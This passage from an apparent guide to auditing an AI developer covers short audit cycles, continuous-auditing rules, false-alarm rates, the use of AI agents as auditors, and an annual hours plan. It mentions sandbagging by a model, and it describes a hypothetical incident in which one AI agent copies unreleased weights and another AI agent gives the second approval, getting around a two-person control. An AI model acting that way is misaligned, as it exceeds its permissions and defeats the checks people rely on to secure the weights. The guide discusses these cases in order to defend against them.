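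If the auditors expect three crossed thresholds, four amendments, eight serious incidents and one government order in a year, the first looks at these events would take 880 hours. They need a reserve well above that, because some first looks will lead to full audits.

The auditors have direct access to the test results, the incident log and the framework's version history, so that nobody can delay an audit by postponing a decision. After an incident, they save the logs and then keep out of the way until the responders have contained it.

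### Short cycles and early findings

Agile auditing splits an audit into short cycles and reports results at the end of each one, as software teams do. The example developer's auditors split the 800-hour weight security audit into five cycles of two weeks. In the first, they find every copy of the weights, and in the second, they establish who can read them. The remaining cycles cover transfers, then insiders and suppliers, and finally the alarms. At the end of each cycle, the auditors give the managers concerned a page of findings. They send urgent findings to the incident team at once.

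A finding from the first cycle reaches managers eight weeks before the end of the audit, and one from the last cycle reaches them at the end, as before, so the average gain is four weeks. The auditors earlier estimated that this audit is worth $1.8 million a year, so getting its benefits four weeks sooner is worth about $138,000. That is about the value of 61 hours of work on the audit, so the short cycles aren't worthwhile if the extra meetings and reports take longer than that and the auditors could have spent the time on equally valuable work.

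Early findings are also more likely to be wrong. The auditors might report 12 unlisted copies of the weights and learn a week later that two were on the register under another name. They therefore mark early findings as provisional and give managers two days to correct factual errors. If a manager fixes a defect immediately, the final report still lists it, marked as fixed, because the board needs to know that the control failed.

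### Continuous auditing since AT&T

Continuous auditing means frequently running automated audit tests on a company's records instead of checking occasional samples. AT&T Bell Laboratories did early work on it from 1986 to 1991, according to slides from Rutgers University. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991; reprinted 2018) describes a system built for AT&T's internal auditors, who had to examine very large computer systems that left no paper records.

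*CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) describes how the system copied reports that managers already used and sent them over a network to a separate audit computer. This avoided installing audit software inside the billing system, which could have slowed billing. The audit computer extracted figures such as the number of bills due, the number held back because of serious errors, and the total billed, then checked whether they agreed with each other.

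For example, the amount billed should equal the value of the invoices received, minus those that failed checks, adjusted for any change in the amount held back. If $10 million of invoices arrived, $0.3 million failed and the amount held back rose by $0.2 million, AT&T should have billed $9.5 million, and a total of $9.1 million would raise an alarm.

Vasarhelyi recommends four levels of alarm. The first and lowest concerns faults in the audit system itself. The second goes to operating managers, the third calls in an auditor, and the fourth warns senior management of a crisis.

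A modern system has the same basic steps. A data feed supplies records, a rule tests them, and a record that breaks the rule becomes an exception. Someone then triages the exception by deciding whether it is real and how urgent it is, and follows up until the cause is gone.

The feed can fail without anyone noticing. On September 24, 2026, Anthropic stopped including file names and document titles in the activity feed it offers to business customers, including for past activity. Customers could still look them up with a different access key. But a customer whose rule searched the feed for file names containing "payroll" would have stopped receiving alerts, and might have assumed there were no violations. The example developer's auditors therefore plant a harmless violation of each rule every week to check that it still triggers an alert.

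### Four rules for an AI developer

The example developer's auditors begin with these rules:

```
RULE 1: UNAPPROVED MODEL
Every hour, for each model version in the request log:
    if it has no approval,
    or its approval is later than its first customer request:
        alert the chief audit executive

RULE 2: UNNECESSARY ACCESS TO WEIGHTS
Every day, for each account that can read model weights:
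    if its owner has left or nobody owns it,
    or it has not read the weights for 90 days
       and is not an approved emergency account:
        alert the chief security officer

RULE 3: UNSCREENED REQUESTS
Every day, for each product:
    if more than 0.1% of answered requests
       are missing from the safety filter's log:
        alert the head of safeguards

RULE 4: LATE LEGAL DECISION
Every hour, for each serious incident:
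    if more than 24 hours have passed since the first alert
       and no lawyer has recorded whether to report it:
        alert the general counsel and the chief audit executive
```

Like AT&T's billing check, Rule 3 compares two totals that should match. This comparison would have revealed the voice service that engineers forgot to connect to the classifier, but it would not show whether the classifier made the right decision about a request.

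These rules can gradually turn auditors into operators. If the security team stops checking accounts because the audit unit's rule does it, the auditors are running a control they can no longer audit. Compact's *Continuous auditing continuous monitoring* describes continuous monitoring as management's responsibility. Once a rule works well, the example developer's auditors hand it over to the managers concerned and from then on only test it, by planting violations.

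### The false alarm problem

Suppose 6 of the year's 600 changes to released models break the rules. An automatic check catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of sound changes. It should produce about 5 true alerts (6 × 0.9 = 5.4) and 30 false ones (594 × 0.05 = 29.7). The share of alerts that are true is:

5.4 ÷ (5.4 + 29.7) = 15%

Even with a check that sounds accurate, about six out of seven alerts are therefore false, because compliant changes are much more common than violations. A more sensitive check would barely reduce that share.

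| Version of the check | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 5.4 | 29.7 | 15% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 5% | 6.0 | 29.7 | 17% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 5.4 | 5.9 | 48% |

Sorting all 35 alerts at half an hour each takes less than 18 hours a year, while examining every change would take 1,800. The greater danger is that someone who has just closed six false alerts will expect the seventh to be false too.

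The auditors can often remove false alerts by finding what the alerts have in common. At the example developer, 18 of the 30 false alerts come from one team that records its approvals in a different system. Adding that system to the data feed cuts the false alerts to 12 without missing any more violations. Vasarhelyi warns that most organisations lack the data and experience to set good alarm limits at the start, so a new rule needs a trial period.

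A lack of alerts from the system doesn't prove compliance either. If the check has a 90% chance of catching each violation, independently of the others, it has only a 53% chance of catching all six. The auditors still need their random sample of changes, which might reveal a kind of violation that nobody wrote a rule for.

The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on volume. A rule that tests a million agent actions a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them produces 1,000 false alerts daily.

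### Evidence on speed and quality

Continuous auditing should find lasting faults sooner, but only those that a rule can recognise. If a fault is equally likely to begin at any time and the test always catches it, a yearly test finds it after six months on average and a daily test after half a day.

The evidence that audits get better is weaker. Vasarhelyi tested AT&T's prototype on two very large financial systems and expected deeper, more reliable examinations, probably at a higher start-up cost. The auditors needed information from far more experts than they had planned. This is useful experience from someone who built the system, but the improvement in quality was inferred from the design, not measured. Compact reports from an online survey that continuous auditing is gaining ground, partly in the hope of greater efficiency, but that hope is not evidence that the software saved time.

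The case for short cycles has the same limit, since the calculation for the weight audit assumes that five small audits find as much as one large one. The example developer can collect its own evidence by recording, for each finding, when the fault began, when the auditors found it, when management fixed it, and whether the finding later proved wrong. It can then compare audits run in short cycles with similar ones run the old way. With perhaps ten of each, only a large difference would be convincing.

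### AI agents as audit tools

AI agents can now do much of the routine audit work. In November 2025, Anthropic extended a trial version of Claude for Excel to more customers, including businesses. By February 2026, Claude could run scheduled tasks, and since October an agent has been able to split a job, such as reviewing hundreds of documents, among many other agents. These are product announcements, so they show what auditors can try but not how well it works.

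METR's November update suggests where agents will be reliable. Models did better on tasks with checkable answers than on tasks requiring judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is an audit, but deciding whether a manager's excuse is good enough is probably more like them than like matching approvals to launch dates.

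A 50% time horizon is also a low standard for an auditor, who can't report a result that is wrong half the time. The example developer's auditors therefore test an agent before using it. They hide 20 faulty change requests among the real ones, and the agent finds 18. Its detection rate is 90%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The auditors read everything the agent flags and a random sample of what it passes, and a named person signs each conclusion.

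The developer's own model is the obvious agent for the job because it is cheap, capable and already has access to the company's systems, but the people under audit train it, write its system prompt and choose its filters. One of them could make it more lenient without touching the audit file. It may also share the weaknesses of the model it examines. Since a model such as Astra can underperform undetected when told to, an auditing model's failure to find a problem with its own developer is weak evidence that there is none.

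Using a competitor's model removes some of these problems but creates a confidentiality risk. Anthropic, for example, requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5.2 unless it expressly authorises an exception. A rival that used Fable to search its security logs would normally leave those records with Anthropic for a month.

The example developer's auditors choose a model with openly available weights and run it on their own machines. It may be less capable than the company's newest model, but they control its version and instructions, so nobody can change either without their knowledge. They use the company's own model for work that a person can easily check, such as recalculating invoices. To check whether the company's models behaved safely, they use the open model and read the most important logs themselves.

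### The example developer's year

If ten auditors each have 1,400 working hours a year after holidays, training and planning, the team has 14,000 hours. Based on its ranking of the units, the team allocates 7,000 hours to safety and security, 4,200 to finance and law, and 2,800 to the reserve.

| Hours of audit work | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and research clusters | 800 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
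| Evaluations and release decisions | 350 | 350 | 350 | 350 | 1,400 |
| Changes to released models; misuse safeguards | 200 | 500 | 500 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Internal models and AI agents | 0 | 0 | 500 | 400 | 900 |
| Incidents and staff concerns | 0 | 500 | 200 | 100 | 800 |
| Safety framework | 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 600 |
| Suppliers | 0 | 100 | 150 | 150 | 400 |
| Automatic rules | 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 400 |
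| **Safety and security** | **1,750** | **1,750** | **1,750** | **1,750** | **7,000** |
| **Finance and law** | **1,300** | **900** | **900** | **1,100** | **4,200** |
| **Reserve** | **450** | **850** | **850** | **650** | **2,800** |
| **Total** | **3,500** | **3,500** | **3,500** | **3,500** | **14,000** |

Weight security comes first because it has the highest value per hour. The auditors spread release work evenly because the six launch dates will move. Finance takes more time in winter, when the accountants close the year's books, and the reserve is smaller then. If any of the reserve is left in November, the auditors start the next audit on their ranked list.

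On May 12, an AI agent trying to speed up an experiment asks to copy an unreleased model to a research cluster that has no limit on outbound data. An engineer approves the request. A second AI agent gives the other approval, which the system accepts because it counts any account as a person. The security team finds the copy 19 hours later and sees no sign that anyone took it.

The auditors save the logs that day. Once the security team has removed the copy, the auditors spend 60 hours from the reserve on a first look. They find that agents gave one of the two approvals for 23 of the 310 transfers since February. The first-quarter weight audit missed this because it tested whether an engineer could approve a request twice, and nobody had thought of an agent approving one.

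The chief security officer blocks approvals by agents the same afternoon. The auditors then propose these changes to the plan, and the board approves them on May 29:

| Change in hours | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal models and AI agents | +500 | −200 | 0 | +300 |
| Changes to released models; misuse safeguards | −200 | +200 | 0 | 0 |
| Model weights and research clusters | 0 | 0 | +200 | +200 |
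| Finance and law | 0 | 0 | −200 | −200 |
| Reserve | −300 | 0 | 0 | −300 |

The audit of agents' permissions starts in June instead of July and becomes larger. The 300 hours from the reserve include the first look. In the autumn, the auditors repeat more of the weight security tests, this time with agents attempting the transfers. They make room by dropping the expense audit, which no law requires and which has the lowest value per hour.

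The revised plan uses its hours better, but it moved 200 hours for auditing changes and misuse safeguards from spring to summer. On June 10, the company launched a model whose classifier test had no result.
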